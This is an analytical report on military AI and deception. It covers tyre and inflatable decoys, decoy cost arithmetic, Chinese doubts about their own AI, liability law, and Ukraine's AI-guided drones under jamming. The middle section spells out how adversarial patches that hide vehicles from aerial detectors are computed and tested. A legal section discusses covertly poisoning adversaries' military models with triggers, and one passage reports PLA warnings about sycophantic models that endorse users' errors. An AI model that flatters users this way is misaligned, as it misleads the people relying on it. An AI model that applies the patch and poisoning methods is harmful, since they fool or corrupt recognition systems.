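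Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in a public discussion of AI in 2024. She said that if you put tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated her remark as confirmation of its theory, while The Defense Post more cautiously described confusing such models as the tactic's likely aim.

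The cautious version is closer to what Moore said. She was well placed to know how recognition models respond to tyres, which is what her remark describes. It is weaker evidence of what Russian commanders intended, particularly as Central Command is responsible for the Middle East and not for Ukraine. Her explanation also differs technically from the journalists' one. An image-matching missile compares its camera view with a stored picture, while a learned model looks for features it has associated with aircraft. Tyres might defeat both, but success against one would not prove success against the other.

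It is "anyone's guess" whether the tyres have saved any aircraft, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, and Russia has not said. Comparing how often the same type of missile hit covered and uncovered bombers would help, but no such count is public. Russia's continued use of the tyres is weak evidence that they work, because old tyres cost so little next to a strategic bomber that they would be worth using if they saved one aircraft in a thousand attacks.

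The 2026 war on Iran produced many more stories about decoys, and some of the most popular were false. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that a widely shared video of an inflatable Iranian tank, often accompanied by a claim that Iran owned 900,000 of them, was an AI fake. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found that pictures of aircraft silhouettes painted on an Iranian airfield were also AI fakes. On 4 March, the Israeli military published a real video of a strike on what it described as an Mi-17 helicopter. Viewers speculated that the helicopter was a dummy, but SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* pointed out that no official has confirmed this.

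The field evidence is well known but limited. Russia clearly thinks that tyres are worth trying, and an American official has given a good reason why they might work, but the evidence doesn't show how often they do.

### What decoys cost the attacker

That figure matters because the case for decoys is largely about money. Suppose ten guns stand among twenty decoys, each shot costs $50,000, and every shot destroys whatever it is aimed at. With no decoys and perfect recognition, the attacker would spend $50,000 for each gun it destroys. If the recogniser accepts 90% of the guns as targets but also accepts half of the decoys, the attacker fires 19 shots, 9 at guns and 10 at decoys, and spends about $106,000 for each gun it destroys.

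In general, if *c* is the price of a shot, *r* the share of guns accepted, *f* the share of decoys accepted, *G* the number of guns and *D* the number of decoys, then

cost per gun = *c* × (1 + *fD* / *rG*)

The table keeps the ten guns and twenty decoys and varies the two rates.

| Guns accepted | Decoys accepted | Shots | Guns destroyed | Cost per gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30 | 10 | $150,000 |
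| 90% | 50% | 19 | 9 | $106,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 90% | 25% | 14 | 9 | $78,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 11 | 9 | $61,000 |
| 60% | 10% | 8 | 6 | $67,000 |

Finding 100% of the guns instead of 90% saves only about $6,000 per gun, while rejecting decoys saves much more. But the last row shows the danger of rejecting decoys just by making the software stricter, because four guns are still firing even though the cost per gun looks respectable.

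The defender has to pay for the decoys. Each one wastes an average of *f* × *c* of the attacker's money, which is $25,000 when the recogniser accepts half of them. No prices are public for the Chinese products, so this example assumes $10,000 per decoy. Twenty decoys then cost $200,000 and waste $500,000. The defender's spending equals the attacker's loss when the recogniser accepts 20% of decoys. At 10%, the same twenty decoys waste only $100,000, and wasting $500,000 would take 100 decoys, which cost $1 million.

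Cheaper weapons also restore the balance, because the attacker loses less money to each decoy. A decoy that succeeds half the time wastes an average of $25,000 if the attacker uses a $50,000 missile, but only $2,500 if the attacker uses a $5,000 drone. An army worried about inflatable guns might do better to buy cheaper munitions than smarter ones, if the cheaper ones can still reach and destroy their targets.

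Decoys are more valuable than this arithmetic implies, for two reasons. First, the attacker may run out of ammunition before it runs out of money. With only ten shots, and no way to choose among the objects its software has accepted as guns, it would destroy on average 4.7 guns if the software accepts half of the decoys, and 8.2 if it accepts a tenth. Second, firing exposes the launcher to return fire, which was the lesson of Zhurihe. If each shot carries a 2% chance of losing a $5 million launcher, the expected loss is $100,000 per shot, twice the price of the round. The cost of destroying a gun in the original example then rises from $106,000 to about $317,000.

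To do this calculation for a real system, a buyer needs to know *f*. A trial will give the wrong value if it uses crude decoys that the enemy abandoned years ago. Defense One recommends giving opposing forces in American exercises their own deception kits and including "real and fake" targets in every major exercise.

### How recognition can improve

The obvious way to counter decoys is to use several sensors together. An inflatable gun that looks right to a camera may be too cold for an infrared sensor and give the wrong radar echo. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each accept 90% of real guns and 50% of decoys, their errors are independent, and the attacker fires only when both accept. The attacker then fires at 25% of the decoys but only 81% of the guns. The attacker's cost per gun hit falls from $106,000 to about $81,000, but the share of guns that escape rises from one in ten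 to nearly two in ten.

The gain from a second sensor depends heavily on the two sensors' errors being independent. If the defender puts a heater inside each decoy, the infrared sensor may reject none of the decoys that pass the camera, while still rejecting some real guns. In that case the cost rises to about $112,000, which is more than with the camera alone. But the heater makes the decoy more expensive, and a third sensor would force the defender to add something else.

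China is also pursuing this defence. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software to enhance sensors and fuse their data, including a tool to match intelligence from several sources by the target's location. They advise the United States to respond by investing in deception. Defense One reports that Chinese researchers have also worked on helping underwater drones ignore acoustic decoys.

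Retraining is slower but can defeat a particular trick. Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* noted that photographs of bombers under tyres are useful training data, though Russia could choose a different disguise. How long the benefit lasts probably depends on the decoy. A ground crew can rearrange tyres in an afternoon, but an army cannot reshape thousands of moulded rubber howitzers, so capturing one and photographing it from every side could make the whole stock less effective.

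### China's doubts about its own AI

Chinese specialists see deception as a problem for their own military as well as for the Americans. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles, including untrustworthy AI, vulnerable networks, poor military data, a shortage of high-end sensors, and weak standards for testing and evaluation. Some writers feared that unreliable systems would fire on Chinese troops or start a war by accident.

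More than three quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. They were aimed at Chinese readers, so they are unlikely to be posturing for foreigners. But many authors may not know about the PLA's most secret systems, censors may have removed the harshest criticism, and even the newest articles are now almost four years old.

Later writing suggests that these worries have lasted. Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Several authors warned that enemy camouflage would leave the PLA with a mixture of true and false data that is hard to check, and that an adversary could contaminate the data used by language models. Takagi concluded that the PLA understands the risks but is betting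 on AI anyway because it expects new forms of warfare to make many of today's problems irrelevant. Morris and colleagues found complaints in 2025 about officers who rely too much on automated systems. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily warned in June 2026 about models that flatter their users by endorsing obvious errors. Such a model would do little to help a commander who has mistaken decoys for real guns notice the error.

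The PLA also has less data to train AI on. The Decoder reported that it has little combat experience and lacks many of the classified images and radar signatures that recognition models need. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張, published in a Taiwanese naval journal in 2026, urges Taiwan's navy to develop ways to pollute the data and deceive the software behind Chinese military planning. Counter-AI warfare could therefore hurt China as much as its opponents, and perhaps more if China's testing is as weak as its own experts say.

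### Who is responsible when a deceived weapon kills civilians

Deceiving an enemy's weapon can redirect it toward civilians. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, examines who has the legal duties of an attacker in such cases, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians and taking precautions. He calls the side that activates the AI system the deployer and the side that deceives it the adversary.

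The law of armed conflict generally treats countermeasures as lawful ruses, as it does smokescreens and thermal camouflage, and being deceived does not reduce the deployer's duties. An army that shells a farmhouse because its software mistook a tractor for a howitzer cannot use the enemy's nearby decoys as an excuse. But if a hacker takes control of a weapon and fires it, the hacker is the attacker and takes on those duties.

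Much of what the PLA writers describe falls between these cases. Kwik imagines an army that makes an enemy's system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. The army has not taken control of the weapon, but it has in effect helped choose the victims. Kwik proposes that responsibility should depend on foreseeable harm. If the deceiving army could foresee that its countermeasure would lead to civilian deaths, the countermeasure may itself count as an attack, and the main duty to take precautions may shift to that army.

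On that test, a rubber gun in an empty desert changes nothing, and whoever sets up the handbag trick is probably an attacker. A rubber gun beside a block of flats is a harder case, because its owner and the officer who fires the missile can both see the flats and easily foresee what a missile would do there. Kwik's proposal seems most useful when the deployer could not have detected the deception, however careful they were on the day.

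Poisoned training data is the hardest case, because years may pass between the poisoning and any deaths it causes. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military models, even in peacetime. To limit the danger to civilians, he would design the triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. However, the poisoner cannot test the finished model and would have to predict how another country will train and use it. Conti accepts that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. Kwik fears that each side would accuse the other of being the attacker and both would escape responsibility. An army that had bought the model without rights to its training data would struggle to prove that anyone had poisoned it, or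 that the fault was not its own.

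## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

PLA Daily has suggested attacking an enemy's algorithms with specially crafted inputs, among other methods. The most obvious way to hide a vehicle from aerial detectors with such an input is to fix a printed adversarial patch to its roof. Such patches work well when researchers paste them into photographs on a computer, but there is much less evidence that they work when printed and filmed by a real camera. An Australian trial with three cars found a large effect, an American trial with a Jeep found almost none, and a 2026 test on die-cast model vehicles was too small to resolve the disagreement.

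### Computing a patch

Many detectors, including the widely used YOLOv3, draw boxes around possible objects and give each box an objectness score, from 0 to 1, that estimates how likely it is to contain an object. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the software discards any box that scores lower. An attacker wants the box around a truck to score below that threshold.

To compute a patch, the attacker starts with a rectangle of random colours and pastes it onto the vehicles in a set of aerial photographs. The attacker then changes pixels in small steps, as in the RAND experiment with tiny photographs, but only inside the rectangle and so as to lower the detector's scores. After thousands of rounds, the same pattern can lower the scores of vehicles in new photographs. In general form, the attacker looks for the patch *P* that minimises

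*L*(*P*) = E[*S*(*x*, *T*(*P*))] + *δ* · *N*(*P*) + *γ* · *V*(*P*)

*S* is the highest objectness score in photograph *x* once the patch is in it. The attacker tries to lower the highest score because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal the vehicle. *T* is a set of random changes to the patch's size, angle and brightness, and E is the average over all photographs and random changes. Without that averaging, the pattern might work only at one size and in one light.

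*N* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It is the sum, over all pixels, of the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. *V* is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is larger for a speckled patch than for a smooth one. Speckle does not help against a distant camera, because each camera pixel averages the colours over a piece of the roof. *δ* and *γ* weight the two penalties.

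Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used this formula with *δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 2.5. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied *γ*, the weight on the smoothness penalty, for patches around a car. The patches lowered the detector's scores by an average of 33% with no smoothness penalty, 81% at *γ* = 1, and 47% at *γ* = 40, which made the pattern almost a single colour. Some smoothing therefore made the patches more effective even in digital tests.

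Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, accounted for the limits of printing and distance when computing their decal's pattern. The decal was 2 metres wide, with 256 dots across. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the camera records only about 36 pixels across the decal, so they blurred the pattern to match at every step. They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and found the printed colours about 46% less saturated than the ones they had requested. Restricting the decal to colours the printer could produce made it stronger against some models and weaker against others. In a matched simulation with a 1.2-metre decal, all the constraints together, including a requirement to resemble an ordinary cargo marking, cut the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

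### With and without the enemy's model

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the detector itself, and black-box if the attacker must use a substitute model. In the experiment with tiny photographs, using a substitute made the attack only slightly less effective.

Results on aerial images are less regular. Shrestha and colleagues computed their decal on two models and then tried it on nine others in simulated scenes, counting how often a model lost a vehicle it had found without the decal. DeepLabv3, which they had not used in the calculation, lost 77%. SegFormer-B2, a close relative of one of the models they had used, lost less than 2%. RetinaNet, which they had used, lost only 5%. (DeepLabv3 was a poor detector to begin with, because it found only 27% of the vehicles when they had no decal.)

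An army that cannot try its patches on the enemy's software therefore won't know whether they work until the drones arrive.

### Patches on the roof and around the car

Woo and Lee attacked a version of YOLOv3 retrained on overhead photographs of cars. They compared a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two strips beside it. They measured the average percentage fall in each car's objectness score, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.18 counts as 80%. In the digital test, which used pictures of a side street taken from a height of about 40 metres, the three strips around the car did best, reducing the score by an average of 85.51%.

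They also tried random patterns in the same positions. The table includes a second measure, mean average precision, which combines missed cars and false alarms into one accuracy score. Without a patch, the detector scored 56%.

| Position | Fall in objectness, random pattern | Fall in objectness, computed pattern | Accuracy, random pattern | Accuracy, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 29% | 73% | 20% | 6% |
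| Three strips around the car | 21% | 86% | 27% | 7% |
| Two strips beside the car | 16% | 67% | 40% | 11% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns, rather than the mere presence of a patch, cause most of the drop in the detector's performance. This holds for the objectness scores, but for accuracy it holds only for the two strips beside the car. On the roof, a random pattern cut accuracy from 56% to 20%, a loss of 36 points, compared with 50 points for the computed pattern.

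Their advice on weather also depends on the measure used. They judged it unhelpful to add simulated snow, rain and fog while computing the patches, because doing so made the fall in objectness smaller. But the patches computed with simulated weather reduced the detector's accuracy more than those computed without it, in all three positions.

The outdoor tests measured the detector's average score in video frames with a printed patch, divided by its average in frames without one. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. On the side street, the ratio was 0.197 to 0.343 for roof patches, but 0.429 and 0.748 for strips around the car. Roof patches were therefore the stronger attack, the reverse of the ranking in digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with it.

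All eleven of these outdoor ratios and the video frame totals match those that Du and colleagues published in 2021, and Woo and Lee cite that work in the caption to their results. The two papers therefore count as one outdoor trial.

Du and colleagues filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They recorded 7,351 frames with and without patches. The frames show only three cars and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent images would be. The range of 0.197 to 0.343 leaves out the car park, where the roof patches gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. For a car that scores 0.9 without a patch, a ratio of 0.197 lowers the score to 0.18 and the detector misses the car, while a ratio of 0.746 lowers it to 0.67 and the detector still finds the car.

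### Why the test needs a plain sheet

A patch covers part of a car's roof, as any sheet of paper would, and also carries a computed pattern. Comparing a patched car only with a bare one therefore can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. The right control is a plain object of the same size, in the same place and light, because it differs from the patch only in its pattern.

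If a tarpaulin hides a vehicle as well as a printed patch does, the enemy doesn't need to know anything about the detection model, so the buyer gains nothing by keeping it secret. Training the detector to resist computed patterns would also address the wrong weakness.

Du and colleagues tested random patterns as controls digitally but not outdoors. In the digital tests, a random roof pattern lowered scores by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. The printed roof patches lowered scores by 66% to 80% in the side street, so the computed pattern probably added a good deal there. In the car park, they lowered scores by 49% and 25% on two of the three cars, no better than the random pattern did digitally. This comparison is rough because the digital and outdoor measures differ slightly. Testing a printed random pattern outdoors would have allowed a direct comparison.

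Shrestha and colleagues used a size-matched control for every attack rate in their main comparison, usually the cargo marking from which they had optimised the decal. SegFormer-B0, one of the two models used to compute the decal, lost 12.7% of vehicles under the decal, 0.1% under the original marking and 8.2% under a plain grey square. The decal therefore gains 12.6 points over the marking but only 4.5 over the square, so matching the size is not enough to make a control fair. The grey square is also the easiest of the three for an army to obtain.

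On the four object detectors tested, the original marking alone accounted for about a third to nine-tenths of the losses, and the computed pattern added at most 2.6 points.

### Printing the decal

In the simulation, the decal's effect faded quickly with distance. From almost directly overhead, SegFormer-B0 lost 69% of vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The decal also stopped working when the camera was far to one side.

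Another simulation helps explain why patches look so much more effective in individual pictures than in use. Shrestha and colleagues picked 24 frames and computed a separate printable pattern for each. All 24 patterns succeeded, while the single decal, which had to work on every vehicle from every height, succeeded in 10 of the same frames. An army can't print a new pattern for each frame of an enemy's video, so the single decal is the relevant test.

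They then printed the decal at a reduced scale, put it on two die-cast vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. The camera distances imitated real flight heights, and 21 pairs fell within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

With no successes in *n* independent trials, the highest success rate that still fits the data at 95% confidence is

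1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 21 trials, this is 13.3%. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was lower, at 12.1%, so the print test does not rule it out. If the decal worked 12.1% of the time, 21 failures in a row would still happen in about one in 15 such tests.

The limit may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing the simulated rate from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs. They excluded one success from the calculation because the photograph imitated a height below the simulated range. That success fits the pattern of patches working best at close range, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate.

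### The Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the negative American result. The RAND report by Zhang and colleagues, published later that year, evidently describes the same trial. A drone filmed a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, with patches on the Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route.

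In computer tests, the larger patch reduced the accuracy of the team's best model from 71% to 2%. Outdoors, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues describe some effect at about 100 feet (30 metres), where the models still detected the Jeep but marked it as two objects, and no effect from higher up.

Size was probably the main problem. When the team shrank a pasted patch to 89.5% of its original size, the effect disappeared. The printed patches had changed size far more. One would have been 48 metres wide on the ground in the satellite pictures used to compute it, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide. The team also computed only one patch to tolerate changes in size. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that all physical patches would fail.

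Du and colleagues gave their attacker much better information. They computed the patches on photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights, using the exact detector they wanted to defeat. The two trials are compatible, because a patch can work when the attacker knows how the camera will view it and fail completely when the attacker guesses badly. An army would usually have to guess the height and the detection model, but if it is defending an airfield, it can photograph the ground from its own drones as often as it likes.

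### Nets, paint and patches

Both RAND studies argue that an army can often hide vehicles more cheaply by ordinary means. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone can make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. A camouflage net also hides vehicles from human observers, whereas a bright patch may attract their attention. Printed patterns have no effect on radar.

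This is a sensible judgement, but neither study compared a patch with a net. Zhang and colleagues made a direct comparison using voice recordings. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% after a computed attack, 56% with ordinary static, and 32% when they reduced the sampling rate. The comparison was a little unfair to the computed attack, because its designers had made it for use against transcription software.

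Zhang and colleagues also argue that video makes patches nearly useless for moving vehicles. If a patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector will still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer. Even with independent errors, the average time to detection rises from 3.3 seconds to 5.6 minutes if the software ignores isolated detections and requires two in a row.

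The estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field applies only if the camera flies higher with the same lens. A longer lens puts more of the pixels the detector needs on a distant truck, but it also puts more on a patch on the truck's roof, so the patch might not have to be that large.

One reason to take patches seriously is the expectation that attacks will improve. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in audio. While they were working, other researchers developed an attack on speaker recognition that needed no copy of the model and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air, though in quiet laboratories. For aerial images, *CBA* (2023) moved the pattern from the target to the background. But the best outdoor results in these studies still date from 2021, and the 2026 print test detected no effect at realistic heights.

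A patch also doesn't have to work every time. If a truck is worth $200,000 and a decal costs $100, the decal pays for itself by raising the truck's chance of surviving an attack by 0.05 percentage points. A low success rate is therefore a weak objection to patches. A stronger objection is that the same calculation applies to ordinary concealment, such as a net that might raise the truck's chance of survival by 20 points. An army could also print the pattern on a cover it was going to use anyway. For now, a buyer with limited test time should probably test nets, paint and plain covers first, then add computed patches.

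### What to ask about a robustness figure

If a vendor reports that its detector "resists 95% of patch attacks", the buyer should first ask for the counts behind the percentage. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 vehicles without patches, and 81 of those 90 when patches are added. Detector B finds only 40 of the same 100 without patches, and 38 of those 40 with them. B resists 95% of attacks and A only 90%, but A is much better because it finds more than twice as many patched vehicles.

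The buyer also needs to know how many vehicles the detector finds when their roofs are covered with plain sheets. If detector A finds 90 vehicles uncovered, 83 under plain sheets and 81 under the printed pattern, then covering the roof accounts for seven of the nine lost detections and the pattern for two. In that case, training on pictures of partly covered vehicles would probably help more than a special defence against patches.

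The quality of the attack is harder to judge. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on a model called UPerNet-Swin-T had a success rate of 0.5%, about the same as their control, because the calculation had failed to converge. That result could have been mistaken for immunity. After they changed the method, the success rate against the same model rose to 5.9%. A vendor has little reason to look for such faults in an attack that its own product survives. The buyer can ask to see the same attack succeed against an undefended detector, or bring in outside attackers like those in the SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

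Camera height and angle can affect test results more than the choice of product does, so a vendor could get almost any figure it wanted by choosing where to fly. Results should cover the heights and angles at which the buyer will use the system, and give the number of pixels across each vehicle. The buyer should also ask whether the test used printed patches or pasted them into images digitally. Printing and distance usually weaken an attack, so good results against pasted patches are fairly reassuring, and a system that does badly against them should get an outdoor trial before anyone rejects it.

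To show with 95% confidence that a patch works less than 5% of the time, a vendor needs 59 independent trials in which the patch never works, or 299 to show that it works less than 1% of the time. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the vendor has to vary the vehicles, places and days.

An update can make a detector look more robust than it is. A patch computed for the old model will often work less well on the new one just because the model has changed, so a vendor that keeps testing with old patches may report an improvement without having added any defence. The contract should require the vendor to test each version with new patches computed against that version.

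## Ukraine's AI-guided drones and Russian jamming

AI spread in Ukraine largely as a way to defeat Russian jamming, which sent satellite-guided munitions off course and cut the radio links between drones and their pilots. Ukrainian companies responded with small onboard computers that steer by camera. Russia has since begun to interfere with what the cameras see.

### Satellite-guided weapons in 2023

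The Excalibur, an American artillery shell, steers itself to coordinates that the gun crew enters before firing. An inertial navigation system estimates the shell's position from its movements, and satellite signals correct the estimate during flight. An enemy can jam or falsify these signals.

Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 of these shells, fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post, which drew on American newspapers' accounts of the confidential study. The cost per successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Two artillery commanders said the problem led Ukraine to stop using the shell, according to The Japan Times (2024).

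The evidence for a decline is strong, but its exact size is uncertain. According to the Sun Journal, the researchers cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts went unobserved. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because a fall from 55% to 6% should multiply the cost per hit by about nine, but the reported rise is only a little over sixfold. Kyiv Post raises other possible causes of the decline, such as wrong target coordinates and crews skipping programming steps.

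Jamming is still the best explanation, because other satellite-guided weapons also became less accurate. Ukraine began using the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, in February 2023, and its hit rate dropped within weeks. Some bombs missed by 20 metres and others by more than a kilometre. The US Air Force says a JDAM should land within about 30 metres even without satellite signals, if the aircraft gives it a good starting position. The worst misses therefore suggest false signals or a poor starting position, not just a lost signal.

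Weapons can also be made more resistant to jamming without AI. The JDAM's manufacturer supplied a version that resists jamming better, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to modernised satellite equipment.

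### Piloted drones lose their link

The war's most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies into the target while watching its video feed. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50%, and that new pilots' rate could be as low as 10%. The official named jamming as the main problem, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. These figures are from before AI guidance became common.

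*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes two ways Russian units jam drones. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones as well.

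A pilot can also lose the link without jamming, when the drone drops behind a hill or a building. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres. Onboard steering software removes all of these problems, so any improvement in hit rates comes partly from solving problems other than jamming.

### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the target area by radio. On the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise. If jamming gets worse, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

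After the pilot marks a target on the video feed, the software takes over. One algorithm finds the target in each new camera frame, and another keeps the drone heading toward it. The dive needs no radio link, but if the link survives, the pilot can still nudge a VGI-9 toward thinner armour.

The simplest trackers follow a group of pixels and lose it when the target drives into shadow or behind trees. Newer ones add a recognition model that can find the vehicle again by its shape. A Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that if he marks a point some way off a car, the software moves the mark onto the car (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

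AI guidance works against jamming only if the pilot locks onto the target before the drone enters the jammed area. If a jammer reaches 300 metres, a lock at 500 metres leaves 200 metres to spare, and a lock at 250 metres is too late. CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres. The claim in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that "jamming is impossible" is true only after the lock. Russia can respond by jamming closer to the front line, where the pilot still needs the link. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained of this in 2024.

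### Navigation by stored images

A drone that flies 200 km has to find the right area before it can look for a target. Inertial sensors can estimate its position without satellite signals, but small errors accumulate. Visual navigation corrects these errors by matching the camera's view of roads, rivers and the shape of the land to stored satellite images.

The Ukrainian defence ministry says its "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 km behind the front, combine terrain matching with terminal guidance. An operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square, and software then navigates, looks for military equipment and steers the final dive, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes*. Ukraine's longest-range drones also match terrain, following routes that have more than 1,000 waypoints and cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide.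 But CSIS found that operators, rather than AI, mostly steered the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone known for attacks on Russian oil refineries.

Visual navigation needs distinctive features on the ground. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first use its version only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough detail from higher up. It later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog hides the ground, and fresh snow could make it look different from the stored image.

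### How large is the gain?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and describes strikes using it as three to four times more likely to succeed. Several Ukrainian officers and manufacturers agreed on these numbers in interviews, but the numbers did not come from a controlled trial.

| Source | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it | Basis |
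|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%, new pilots as low as 10% | about 80% | An official's forecast |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with users and makers |
| CSIS, on pilots | 10–15%, highly skilled 30–50% | none given | Interviews with operators |
| The Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | A maker's early results from one brigade |

The gain depends heavily on the baseline. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 4 times, which matches CSIS's headline figure. For a skilled pilot who already hits half the time, the gain would be about 1.5 times. An army with well-trained pilots should therefore expect a much smaller improvement.

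The sources are also less independent than they look. The brigade's results come from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells the guidance modules. CSIS also interviewed him. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, later said she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

It is also unclear which attempts these figures count. If jamming stops half the drones before they lock on, an 80% hit rate after lock-on means that only 40% of launched drones hit their targets. Confirming hits is difficult too. By late 2024, NORDA Dynamics had delivered over 10,000 copies of its targeting software to drone makers. Its chief operating officer could name only three tanks definitely destroyed using the software, along with many strikes on supply targets, because heavy jamming often prevented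 anyone from seeing the result.

Yet a gain as large as the one claimed would be easy to demonstrate. A brigade could fit the module to 20 of 40 otherwise identical drones, assign the drones to targets at random and record the result of every launch. If the true hit rates are 20% without the module and 80% with it, the brigade should see about 4 hits without it and 16 with it. If the module had no effect, a gap that wide would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such trials.

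Even without that trial, the module was probably a good purchase. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70. If the drone costs $500 (an assumed price), the module adds 14%, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 20% to about 23%. If the hit rate actually rises only to 40%, the cost per hit still falls from $2,500 to about $1,400. These figures exclude the work of fitting the module, which for one company's kit can take up to a month for each new drone design.

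### From scepticism to wide use

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition reportedly had trouble with its automatic lock in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video, it locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years called them "raw". He said the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

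Purchase figures for 2024 support this assessment. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it produced.

By autumn 2025, The Kyiv Independent was describing terminal guidance as fairly standard on FPV drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says its large-scale use began in 2025 on FPVs and in 2026 on middle-strike drones. He says Ukraine produces millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, though these totals include drones without AI. The American-made Hornet, a middle-strike model, reportedly costs $6,000 (RFE/RL).

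Both Ukraine and Russia field AI drones. In October 2026, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* reported that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone, whose onboard computer takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres. NPR's reporter watched an unarmed one lock on to a moving car and fly to it while the pilot let go of the controls.

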